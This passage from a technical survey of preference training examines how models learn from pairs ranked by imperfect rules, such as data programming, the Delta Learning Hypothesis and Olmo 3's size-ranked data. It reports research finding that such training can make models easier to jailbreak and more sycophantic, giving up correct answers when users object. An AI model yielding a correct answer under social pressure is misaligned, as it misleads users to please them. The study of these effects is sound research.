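Both parts are the ordinary reward-model loss, and $\beta_2$ sets the weight of the human comparisons. When the language model's answers have become indistinguishable from the golden ones, the reward model can learn nothing more from the first part, for the same reason as in SPIN. If they have become better, the first part trains the reward model to prefer the worse answers. The second part does not depend on the golden answers and can counteract this, at least for answers that resemble the ones people compared. Golden answers cost more to collect than comparisons, so there are fewer of them. The researchers had to give the human comparisons a larger weight to keep the reward model from overfitting to the small golden set. In their experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness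 and harmlessness data, APO improved on several standard methods that used the same human comparisons. APO needs annotators to provide the initial data, but they don't have to judge each new batch of answers.

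## Why a model can improve on pairs ranked by a rule that is often wrong

Every rule ranks the worse answer higher in some pairs, but models trained on pairs ranked this way often improved. They can improve because the errors partly cancel, either across several rules that rank the same pair or across the many pairs that one rule ranks. How much the errors cancel depends on whether they have a common cause.

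### Combining several fallible rules

Researchers studied fallible rules before anyone used them to rank a chatbot's answers. In *Data Programming* (2016), Ratner, De Sa and colleagues wanted to train programs to extract facts from news and scientific papers without paying experts to label thousands of sentences. Instead, users wrote labelling functions, which are short programs that each label some examples and abstain on the rest. One function might check a database to decide whether a sentence links a gene to a disease, and label a few sentences accurately. Another might look for a typical phrase and label many sentences less accurately. The functions may contradict one another.

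Write $\Lambda_i$ for the verdict of rule $i$, which is $+1$, $-1$ or $0$ if it abstains, and $\alpha_i$ for the rule's accuracy when it does give a verdict. If both true labels $Y$ are equally common and the rules make their mistakes independently, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(Y=+1 \mid \Lambda)}{P(Y=-1 \mid \Lambda)} = \sum_i \Lambda_i \log\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}$$

Each rule's vote counts in proportion to the log-odds that the rule is right, so a rule that is right half the time has zero weight. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that this weighting is best for independent voters of known accuracy.

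Suppose three ranking rules are right 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time, and their weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. If the 80 per cent rule ranks answer A higher and the other two rank B higher, A wins by 0.13, so the probability that A is better is about 0.53. A simple majority vote would have picked B. With these weights, the two weaker rules can never outweigh the 80 per cent rule, but they do change the probability that it is right. If all three rank A higher, the probability that A is better is 0.93.

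Ratner and colleagues use this probability to average the model's training loss over the two possible labels. In a reward model, the unanimous pair would push the gap between the two scores towards 2.64 and the disputed pair only towards 0.13, so doubtful verdicts would stay in the data but have little influence.

Nobody knows the accuracies beforehand, but if the rules' mistakes are independent, we can work them out from how often the rules agree. The 80 and 70 per cent rules agree on 62 per cent of pairs, the 80 and 60 per cent rules on 56, and the 70 and 60 per cent rules on 54. Subtracting the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. Each is a product $a_i a_j$, where $a_i = 2\alpha_i - 1$ measures how far a rule with accuracy $\alpha_i$ beats chance. For the 80 per cent rule, $a^2 = 0.24 \times 0.12 / 0.08 = 0.36$, so $a = 0.6$ and the accuracy is 80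 per cent. Ratner and colleagues search for the accuracies that make the observed verdicts most likely, which uses the same information. Either way, we must assume that the rules mostly beat chance, because rules that are right 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the time would agree just as often as these.

The same three accuracies and the same three choices can support either A or B, depending on whether the rules make mistakes on the same pairs. If the 60 per cent rule is wrong whenever the 70 per cent rule is, their agreement on B is weaker evidence, and the probability that A is better rises from 0.53 to 0.67. If the two rules are never wrong on the same pair, they must be right whenever they agree, so B is certainly better.

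Shared mistakes also distort the estimates of accuracy. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which turned the method into working software, gives an extreme example with ten rules. Five always give the same verdict and are right half the time, while the other five are right 99 per cent of the time and err independently. A program that assumes all ten are independent will estimate that the five identical rules are right 100 per cent of the time, because under that assumption nothing else would explain their perfect agreement. The good rules agree with them only half the time, so the program will estimate that the good rules are right only half the time. Snorkel therefore looks for pairs of rules that agree more often than their accuracies would explain, and avoids counting their verdicts twice.

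Rules for ranking chatbot answers probably share mistakes too. A padded answer may come from the larger model, get more votes and pass a length filter, so requiring several such rules to agree, as ALMoST did, protects less against wrong rankings than it seems to.

On three tasks of extracting facts from text, data programming did better than running the same functions in a fixed order and taking the first label, by an average of 2.34 points of F1. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalises both false extractions and missed facts. On a later set of tasks, models trained with Snorkel came within 3.6 per cent, on average, of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets.

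The trained model can also handle cases that no rule covers. One sentence in a medical dataset described a patient whose muscle disease, myasthenia gravis, appeared as weakness after a dose of magnesium. None of the 33 rules, called labelling functions, gave the sentence a label. But a neural network trained on the rules' combined labels for other sentences correctly labelled it as describing a chemical that caused a disease. The network had learned what such sentences have in common, which the rules captured only in part.

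Ratner and colleagues' guarantee for learning from imperfect rules assumes that, once the rules' outputs for an example are known, the example's other features carry no further information about the true label. Ranking rules can easily violate this assumption. For example, if the rule "the longer answer is better" fails because of padding, then seeing the padding gives information about which answer is better beyond what the rule's output provides.

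Later researchers replaced some of the hand-written functions with questions to a language model, as in *Language Models in the Loop* (2022). This resembles AI feedback, but the program still has to reconcile several answers of unknown accuracy.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

A developer with only one rule has no others to compare it with. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that one crude rule can be enough, even if both answers in a pair are worse than what the model in training already writes. The hypothesis is that the model can learn from the difference in quality, or delta, between the two answers. Imitating the better answer would not help the model, and could make it worse.

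The DPO loss shows how this could happen. Suppose that winners come from a source with distribution $p_c$ and losers from a source with distribution $p_r$. Ideal training then gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

by the same reasoning that Chen and colleagues used for SPIN. But here the losers come from a third model instead of the student, so the ratio favours right answers however good the student already is.

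Suppose that on some question the student is right 80 per cent of the time, the source of the winners 60 per cent and the source of the losers 40 per cent. The odds of a right answer are then 2.25 times as high for the winners as for the losers. With $\beta = 2$, training multiplies the student's odds by the square root of that, 1.5, so they rise from 4 to 6, which raises its accuracy to about 86 per cent. Imitating the winners would have pulled its accuracy down towards 60 per cent. The student improves even though the ranking is wrong in nearly a third of the pairs that contain exactly one right answer.

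The same formula makes the student worse on questions where the losers come from the better source. If the two accuracies are swapped, the student's accuracy drops from 80 per cent to about 73. Whether training helps overall depends on which differences between winners and losers the student carries over to new questions.

Geng and colleagues first used a difference they could count, the number of bold headings in an answer. They defined the answer with more headings as better and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta chat model, on about 16,000 examples. The prompts asked for bold headings without giving a number, and the table shows how many the model wrote per answer after training.

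| Training | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Headings written |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO, reversed | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO, no difference | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings made it write fewer headings, because it had been writing about six. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two made it write 81. Reversing the pairs had the opposite effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost none, so the increase came from the difference between the answers in each pair rather than from preference training itself.

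The pairs were equally consistent with "three headings are best" and "more headings are better". The model generalised in the second way, which is itself an inductive bias, and in one answer it turned nearly every word into a heading, for a total of 81. This tendency could help a model surpass its examples, but nobody would want that many headings, and the pairs set no upper limit.

Overall quality is harder to control than headings, so Geng and colleagues used model size as a proxy for it in their next experiment. They trained the 8B Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, so no chosen answer was better than what the 8B model could already write. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but the drop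 with reversed pairs again suggests that the difference between the paired answers caused it.

The larger test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. Its developers at the Allen Institute for AI had continued with preference pairs that cost about $10,000 to annotate. For these pairs, they collected answers from a range of models, many of them much larger, and had GPT-4o choose between them. Geng and colleagues used the same prompts but had no person or model compare the answers. They took every chosen answer from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected answer from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, two small models from Alibaba.

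Before preference training, the 8B model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training on the size-ranked pairs raised its average to 63.4, although the 3B model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 57.5. Training on the original GPT-4o-judged data raised it to 63.0. The two datasets did about equally well, since a 0.4-point difference is too small to mean much, particularly as Geng and colleagues kept the best of several runs, a practice they took from the Tülu developers. The gains were uneven, with accuracy on the MATH benchmark rising from 31.2 to 42.6 while the score on one programming test fell from 86.2 to 84.4.

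The chosen answers averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, so the model was not simply learning to write more. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. They read some of the pairs and found that the 3B model's answers were better in several ways, though none held in every pair. The 3B model got some sums right that the 1.5B model got wrong, gave more detail on factual questions and sometimes explained an answer that the smaller model only stated.

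In the comparison with the Tülu data, both the answers and the judge differ. To test the effect of the judge alone, Geng and colleagues kept the Qwen answers and had GPT-4o rank them again. Its rankings matched the size rule on 80.5 per cent of the pairs, and training on them gave an average of 62.9. But the model trained on GPT-4o's rankings did worse than the one trained on the size rule on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat answers that corrects for length, probably because GPT-4o favours longer answers. It wrote about 200 characters more per answer than the other model.

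The 80.5 per cent figure is the size rule's agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. Geng and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators only about 65 per cent of the time. Their result shows that the size rule could replace GPT-4o as a judge for this pair of models, which is a lower standard than replacing human annotators.

### When the size rule fails to help

The Qwen family has seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, so it offers 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, trained the Tülu model on it, and had GPT-4o score a sample of each Qwen model's answers from 1 to 5. The trained model improved more as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers widened, but gaps beyond about 0.55 points brought no further gain. Both the 3B-over-1.5B pairs and the original Tülu data had gaps wider than this, which helps explain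 why they performed alike.

The quality of the chosen answers mattered less once they were about as good as the student's own. Training the student to prefer the 3B model's answers to worse ones improved it more than training it to imitate the 72B model's answers. This comparison may understate the benefit of imitation, since the student, a Tülu model, had already learned from answers by people and by GPT-4o and may have had little left to gain from more. Chosen answers far below the student's level were less useful. When Qwen 1.5B's answers were ranked over Qwen 0.5B's, the student's average score rose only to 59.3, less than the gap in quality would predict.

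Training on two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. One dataset ranked the 72B model's answers above the 32B model's, and the other ranked them above the 14B model's. The chosen answers were better on average in both, so the ranking rule did not cause the decline. Geng and colleagues noticed that the student became less likely to produce either kind of answer as training went on. DPO only widens the gap between the two probabilities, which can happen while both fall. They guess that when both answers are much better than anything the student writes, lowering their probability may make the student unlearn good habits. This leaves open what a difference between answers needs, besides being large enough, for a model to learn from it.

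### What the theorem assumes about the teachers' errors

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and its true label is 1 if $\langle \theta^*, x \rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector of length one. A model is another vector $\theta$ that labels inputs in the same way. The model's accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$, so accuracy is 100% when the cosine is 1 and 50% when it is 0.

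A student with cosine $\alpha_0$ learns from two teachers with cosines $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$, where $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. Both teachers label each input, and training makes the stronger teacher's label more likely and the weaker teacher's less likely, regardless of which is right. If the teachers agree, the two changes cancel and the student doesn't change. Over many inputs, the student moves in the direction $v = \theta_c - \theta_r$, where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the teachers' unit vectors.

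Because the stronger teacher lies closer to $\theta^*$, this direction always has a component towards the truth. It also has a component $v_\perp$ at right angles to the truth, which is the difference between the two teachers' errors. Let $u_\perp$ be the corresponding part of the student's own vector, scaled to length one before splitting off this part. Training can improve the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0 \,\langle u_\perp, v_\perp \rangle \;>\; 0$$

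The first term is the useful signal. It grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. The inner product in the second term is large when the student's errors point in the same direction as the difference between the teachers' errors, and training then makes the student's errors worse.

For example, two teachers with cosines 0.3 and 0.1 are right about 60 and 53 per cent of the time, and a student with cosine 0.6 is right about 70 per cent of the time. The useful term is $0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.128$, so the inner product must stay below $0.128 / 0.6$, or about 0.21, for the student to improve. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, the teachers disagree on about half the inputs, and only those inputs affect what the student learns. The student can therefore learn from the ranking even though the stronger teacher is right on only 57 per cent of them.

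The theorem assumes the condition holds. To argue that it usually does, Geng and colleagues assume that each teacher's errors point in a random direction, unrelated to the student's errors or the other teacher's. In many dimensions, random directions are nearly at right angles. In the example, the inner product would typically be about 0.37 above or below zero with 10 dimensions, which often breaks the condition, but only about 0.035 with 1,000. They calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least nine in ten random pairs of teachers with 70 and 60 per cent accuracy would improve a student with 80 per cent accuracy.

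Real language models do not make random errors, because they learn from much the same text. Errors that both teachers share do little harm, because subtracting one teacher from the other largely cancels them. Errors that the student shares with the stronger teacher but not the weaker one are the problem. In the example, a correlation of 0.28 between the student's errors and the stronger teacher's is enough to break the condition if the weaker teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's. This might happen if the student and the stronger teacher both tend to invent plausible details, while the weaker teacher writes too clumsily to do so.

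The theorem also gives little indication of how much a student gains. If the errors are unrelated, the student in the example can improve from 70.5 per cent accuracy to 70.8 at best. With further training, the teachers' errors outweigh the gain and accuracy falls towards 55 per cent, so the theorem requires stopping early. If the two teachers' errors had a correlation of 0.9 but were still unrelated to the student's, the same gap could take the student to about 73 per cent. This may be one reason why two models from the same family make good teachers, although Geng and colleagues did not test it. Their experiments produced larger gains than the example, using language models that are far more complicated than a single vector. The theorem therefore shows that a student can learn from two weaker teachers, but it does not explain the 63.4 result.

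### Olmo 3

By the end of 2025, the size rule was being used to train a complete family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think versions, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, had already been trained to imitate such reasoning. Further training to imitate Qwen 3 32B, one of the few models whose reasoning was openly available, made them worse. The developers found that Qwen's answers were still useful as winners when paired with much poorer ones.

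For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen 3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, both with their reasoning. The developers used such a small model for the rejected answers to make the gap between the two as wide as possible. They filtered the chosen answers, for example to remove those in which the model identified itself as Qwen, but did not filter the rejected ones because they thought a mistake there might make the contrast more useful.

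After this stage, the 7B Think model's score rose from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and from 57.6 to 62.7 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. It fell by two points each on the easier MATH problems and a test of following precise instructions. Size-ranked pairs could therefore improve a model that imitation no longer helped, though judged pairs might have improved it more. The developers did not use judged pairs because judging requires answers from a varied pool of models, and too few models with open reasoning existed.

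The Instruct versions answer directly, without writing out their reasoning, so many more models could supply answers for them. The developers combined size-ranked pairs with pairs that a language model had judged. The size-ranked pairs provided a consistent gap in ability between two fixed models, and the judged pairs added contrasts from a more diverse set of models. Ettinger and colleagues report that the two kinds of data gave complementary gains. A mixture also depends less on the peculiarities of any two models, which is a sensible precaution because later attempts to train on a single pair of models sometimes failed.

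Most of the benchmarks in these experiments measure capability: knowledge, mathematics, programming and following instructions. They more often test whether an answer is correct than whether it is what people would want. Larger models are usually more capable, so it is unsurprising that the size rule works on these tests.

The rule can rank answers wrongly on safety. Geng and colleagues tested whether their models resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Qwen 2.5 3B resisted less often than the 1.5B model, averaging 57.6 against 71.1 on three tests, so ranking the 3B model's answers higher favoured the more easily tricked model. Training on these pairs raised the eleven-benchmark average the most, but it also lowered the Tülu model's jailbreak average the most, from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the GPT-4o-judged data lowered it to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues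 suspect that the prompts common to both datasets caused part of the drop.

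## What else a model learns when a rule does the ranking

Training on size-ranked pairs made the Tülu model better at mathematics but also easier to trick. DPO makes a model more likely to produce whatever is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, whether or not developers want it. If the larger model reasons more accurately but also uses more bullet points, training reinforces both.

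### How a fixed pair of models gives the label away

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how well such a habit can predict the label when the same two models write every pair. They were interested in spurious features, which a developer would like the student to ignore. Suppose that a share $p_c$ of the chosen answers and a share $p_r$ of the rejected ones contain bullet points. A guesser sees only whether each answer has bullet points and has to guess which one the rule marked as chosen. If bullet points are commoner in the chosen answers, the best strategy is to pick the answer that has them and toss a coin if both or neither do. When the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

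$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If bullet points are more common in the rejected answers, the guesser should pick the answer without them, so the general formula for its accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p_c - p_r|$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected answers with bullet points. The formula holds even if bullet points in the two answers aren't independent, because the share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has them, minus the share in which only the rejected answer does, is always $p_c - p_r$.

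Suppose 80 per cent of chosen answers and 30 per cent of rejected ones have bullet points ($p_c = 0.8$, $p_r = 0.3$). The guess is right in the 56 per cent of pairs where only the chosen answer has them and wrong in the 6 per cent where only the rejected answer does. The coin decides the other 38 per cent and gets half of them right, which adds 19 points and makes the overall accuracy 75 per cent. The formula applies to good features as well. If the larger model is right 70 per cent of the time and the smaller one 50 per cent, correctness predicts the label with only 60 per cent accuracy, so a student could predict the labels better from bullet points than from correctness.

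More data does not help, because the formula does not include the number of pairs. The values 0.8 and 0.3 describe tendencies of the two models, which stay the same however many pairs are collected. A larger dataset only makes the shortcut more dependable. The guesser's success rate would typically be about 3 points away from 75 per cent in a sample of 100 pairs, and about 0.3 points away in a sample of 10,000.

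An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its mathematics answers and 30 per cent of its programming answers, while the smaller model uses them in 30 per cent and 80 per cent respectively. If the dataset has equal numbers of each kind of question, both models use bullet points 55 per cent of the time, and the formula gives 50 per cent, no better than chance. But the student can distinguish the two subjects, and within each one bullet points again predict the label 75 per cent of the time.

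When many models write the answers and a judge ranks them, the same model can write the winner in one comparison and the loser in another. Curci and colleagues show that the shortcut then disappears on average if the judge considers only quality and quality is unrelated to the spurious feature. The second condition often fails. For example, if stronger models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label no matter how many models are used.

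### Single pairs against many models

Curci and colleagues tested this on the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. The original answers came from many models, and a language model had judged them. The researchers kept the prompts but generated new answers with a single pair of models, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. They repeated this with five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. For some student models, they also built a dataset with answers from nine models and no judge. The table gives the average change in benchmark score, in percentage points, across four benchmarks for OLMo 2 1B and seven for the other student models.

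| Trained model | Many writers, AI judge | Single pairs (average of five) | Nine writers, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The two Qwen3 pairs improved OLMo 2 1B slightly, by 0.67 points at most, and the other three pairs made it slightly worse.

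During training, the students learned to order the single-pair data. They preferred the chosen answer about 27 per cent more often than students trained on the original data did, yet their benchmark scores hardly moved. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign that the students were learning to recognise the writer. They also trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems by eleven formatting features, such as bold text and the way an answer marks its final result. It scored 83 per cent for an OLMo 2 pair and 100 per cent for another pair, on a scale where 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect separation. The researchers did not remove these features and train again, so they have shown that the shortcut was available but not that it caused the poor results.

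The comparison with the original data also changes both the number of writers and the presence of a judge. Curci and colleagues built the nine-writer dataset to separate the two. Because size is a poor guide to quality across model families, they sorted the nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and had a model from a higher tier write each chosen answer than the rejected one. Three of the four students improved more than they had on single pairs, but they closed only about a sixth to two fifths of the gap with training on the judged data.

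Even this partial success may not be due to variety alone. The nine writers were mostly different models from those in the single pairs, and three of the tests used to sort them into tiers were also among the seven used to measure the students. No test questions got into the training data, but the procedure favoured writers who were good at those tests, and by far the most consistent gains came on one of them, a test of following precise instructions. When the researchers mixed the writers from the single pairs, the four students changed by +0.79, +1.21, +0.11 and +0.49 points, hardly more than with single pairs. More writers probably help a little, and the judge may account for much of the rest.

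These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier successes. Geng and colleagues matched the results of judged data with both Tülu and OLMo 2 7B, a larger version of the model in the first row of the table. Size-ranked pairs raised OLMo 2 7B's average on eleven benchmarks from 50.0 to 55.0, and the judged pairs that its developers had used raised it to 54.8.

The choice of models to write the responses cannot be the whole explanation. One of the model pairs Curci and colleagues used, Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, also produced Olmo 3's size-ranked data. Training on its responses raised OLMo 2 1B's score by 0.67 points, but when Olmo 3's developers trained a 7B model on such response pairs alone, its average on nine benchmarks rose from 51.9 to 57.6. Training that model on judged pairs alone raised the average to 57.4, and combining the two kinds raised it to 60.4. Unsuitable prompts are not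 an obvious explanation either, because the OLMo 2 1B experiment took its prompts from that model's own preference data.

The student's strength seems a likelier reason. OLMo 2 1B solved only about 15 per cent of the problems on a mathematics test before preference training. A student that weak may be unable to learn how the larger model reasons and may copy its formatting instead. Curci and colleagues did train three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on single-pair data, and their scores changed by −2.99, −0.71 and +0.76 points. But these were finished chat models, and even the judged data improved them by less than 2 points. The Tülu and OLMo models in the successful experiments had not been through preference training and had more room to improve.

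The training settings also differed. Curci and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for single-pair data because higher rates severely damaged the model. Settling the question would require varying the student's size while holding the writers, prompts and tests fixed, which nobody has done yet.

### Giving up correct answers

A model's benchmark averages can rise while it picks up a habit that the benchmarks don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tests for sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, that all 49 models studied could answer correctly. After each correct answer, a simulated user objected without naming another option. The eleven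 objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The rate of sycophantic agreement is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong option, averaged over the objections.

The 7B Instruct version of Olmo 3 gave way in 12 per cent of cases after supervised fine-tuning and in 32 per cent after the preference stage. The rate stayed at about that level through reinforcement learning. Almost all the preference data was split equally between size-ranked pairs and pairs judged by GPT-4.1, so Blank and colleagues trained the model on each half separately. The rate was 21 per cent with the judged half. With the size-ranked half, it was 35 per cent according to their text and 38 per cent according to their table, both higher than with the full dataset.

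They then reversed the labels on the size-ranked pairs, so that the small model's answers counted as better, and the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. The reversed model was worse overall and often failed to give a readable answer on the full MMLU test. But it still answered the 1,000 selected questions correctly before the objection and gave readable replies after it, so broken output doesn't explain the low rate.

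The student ended up far more compliant than either of the models that wrote its training answers. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, complied in 13.6 per cent of cases, and Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, in 0.6 per cent. Similarly, Geng and colleagues' model learned from answers with three headings and then wrote 81. In both cases the student moved in the direction of the difference between the rejected and chosen answers, and continued past the chosen ones.

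If the difference matters, the student's rate should depend on the ratio of the two writers' rates. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on different pairs of writers and compared each student's rate with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers. This log ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows some of the pairs, with rates in per cent. The student's rate before preference training was 12.5 per cent.

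| Chosen answers from | Rate | Rejected answers from | Rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 13.6 | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7 | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9 | Llama 3.2 1B | 24.2 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.4 | OLMo 2 32B | 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 27.1 | OLMo 2 7B | 46.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.3 | Qwen3 4B | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 6.7 | Qwen3 14B | 5.3 | 6.6 |

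Training the student to prefer Qwen3 4B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's more than doubled how often the student gave in, even though Qwen3 4B itself gave in less often than the student did before training. Training the student to prefer Llama 3.1 8B's answers had a smaller effect. Llama 3.1 8B gave in nearly half the time, but the model it was compared with also gave in fairly often.

The larger model in a pair is often the more compliant one, so students might become more compliant because they learn from more capable models. The OLMo 2 pairs are evidence against this, because the smaller 7B model is the more compliant one and the student's rate rose when its answers were preferred. But the last two rows support that explanation. Qwen3 14B is slightly less compliant than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring its answers nearly doubled the student's rate, and the reverse order halved it. The ratio therefore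 predicts much of the change in the student's rate, but it isn't the only cause.

The effect appears in Tülu 3 as well as Olmo 3. Training on Tülu 3's official preference data, which a GPT model had judged, lowered the model's rate from 11 to 7 per cent. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but used Qwen3 32B to write the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B to write the rejected ones, the rate rose to 27 per cent.

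The increase doesn't depend on DPO either. Blank and colleagues trained the Olmo model on its full preference dataset with six other objectives that learn from chosen and rejected answers. Five of them, including KTO, gave rates between 32 and 44 per cent. The sixth also gave 44 per cent, but about half of that model's replies contained no readable answer, so this figure means little. Training the model only to imitate the chosen answers gave 21 per cent, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the contrast with rejected answers.

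### Why filtering the pairs did not work

Blank and colleagues found no examples of a model giving way in Olmo 3's preference data, though one would expect some. Only 4 per cent of the data consists of conversations with several turns. A user corrected the model on a fact in just 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, and the model did not abandon a right answer in any of them.

A model might still have learned a broader lesson from the data, that agreeing with the user is good. Blank and colleagues had a language model rate how far each answer endorsed the user's position. About 6 per cent of the chosen answers endorsed it, as did about 6 per cent of the rejected ones. When just one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was chosen only about 11 per cent of the time. Anyone who read these pairs would have expected a model trained on them to learn to correct its users.

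The researchers next tried to find the responsible pairs using the model's internal activations. They measured how the activations on the test questions changed during preference training, then removed the pairs whose answers differed in the direction most similar to that change. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63 per cent. Here, removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophantic agreement. Another method scores pairs by how well they fit an instruction to yield to social pressure. With Olmo 3's own training settings, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring size-ranked pairs produced no more sycophantic agreement than training on 25,000 random ones.

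The student's rate rose with the number of random size-ranked pairs, from 14 per cent after 10,000 to 27 per cent after 50,000, and after 75,000 it had about reached the level of the full preference stage. Each pair apparently contributes a little, so there are no particular bad examples for a filter to remove. Blank and colleagues do not know which features of the answers pass on the habit.

The test allowed the model only a single letter in reply to the objection, so a model told to correct itself could not explain why it stood by its answer. Some of the rise may reflect greater obedience to instructions, although a model that obeys by giving a wrong answer is still unhelpful. When the simulated user named a specific wrong option, the Olmo model gave in 97.5 per cent of the time before the preference stage and 96.7 per cent after it, so preference training is very unlikely to have caused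 this. The students all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### Longer answers

Length is easier to see in the data than sycophantic agreement. Curci and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B to the same prompt in 82 per cent of pairs, and Gemma 2 27B wrote a longer answer than Gemma 2 9B in 87 per cent. But the larger OLMo 2 models wrote the longer answer in slightly less than half of the pairs, and those pairs gave some of the worst results for OLMo 2 1B. Length can't explain the failure of single pairs in general, especially as the researchers used a version of DPO that divides by the length of each answer to weaken this bias.

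Olmo 3 found that its size-ranked data favoured long answers, and that its judged data did so almost as much. In a fifth of the size-ranked pairs, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, compared with 538 tokens for the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged. To keep the Instruct models from becoming long-winded, Olmo 3 filtered the chat and multi-turn data to pairs whose answers differed by no more than 100 tokens.

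The filter made the model's answers much shorter but lowered its scores on some tests, particularly in mathematics, where writing out more steps helps. The developers accepted the lower scores because they almost always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves. After reinforcement learning, the model with the filter was better than the one without. The developers suspect that shorter answers helped the 7B model make better use of the 8,000 tokens it had for each answer at that stage.

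Human labels also lead to longer answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of preference learning, cites evidence that annotators prefer longer answers even when quality is held equal. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that after DPO on MultiPref, a set of comparisons by human annotators, a model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote 96 more tokens per answer than before, and one with 8 billion wrote 68 more.

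Correcting for length is difficult because a longer answer is sometimes the better one. One method in the *BA-DPO* comparison, R-DPO, removed 77 to 89 per cent of the added length, but its models then favoured the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length. Another, SamPO, made the answers even longer than plain DPO did.

### Which faults belong to the rule

Annotators and AI judges favour long answers, and a rule can too. The size rule favours length only if the larger model writes more, and in Geng and colleagues' best dataset it wrote slightly less. Rewarding visible agreement is mainly a problem with judges, because people tend to prefer answers that match their views. The size rule ranks answers without regard to what they say to the user, and in Olmo 3's data the chosen answers endorsed the user's position no more often than the rejected ones.

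The single-pair bias comes more from the choice of writers than from the rule. Suppose a judge ranks the answers of the two models in the bullet-point example and prefers the larger model's answer 80.5 per cent of the time, as GPT-4o did with Geng and colleagues' pairs. Even if the judge ignores bullet points, bullet points still predict the label with about 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent under the size rule. A rule that ranks forum answers by votes largely avoids the problem because the answers come from thousands of writers. RLCD still has the problem because its two opposite prompts act as two fixed sources.

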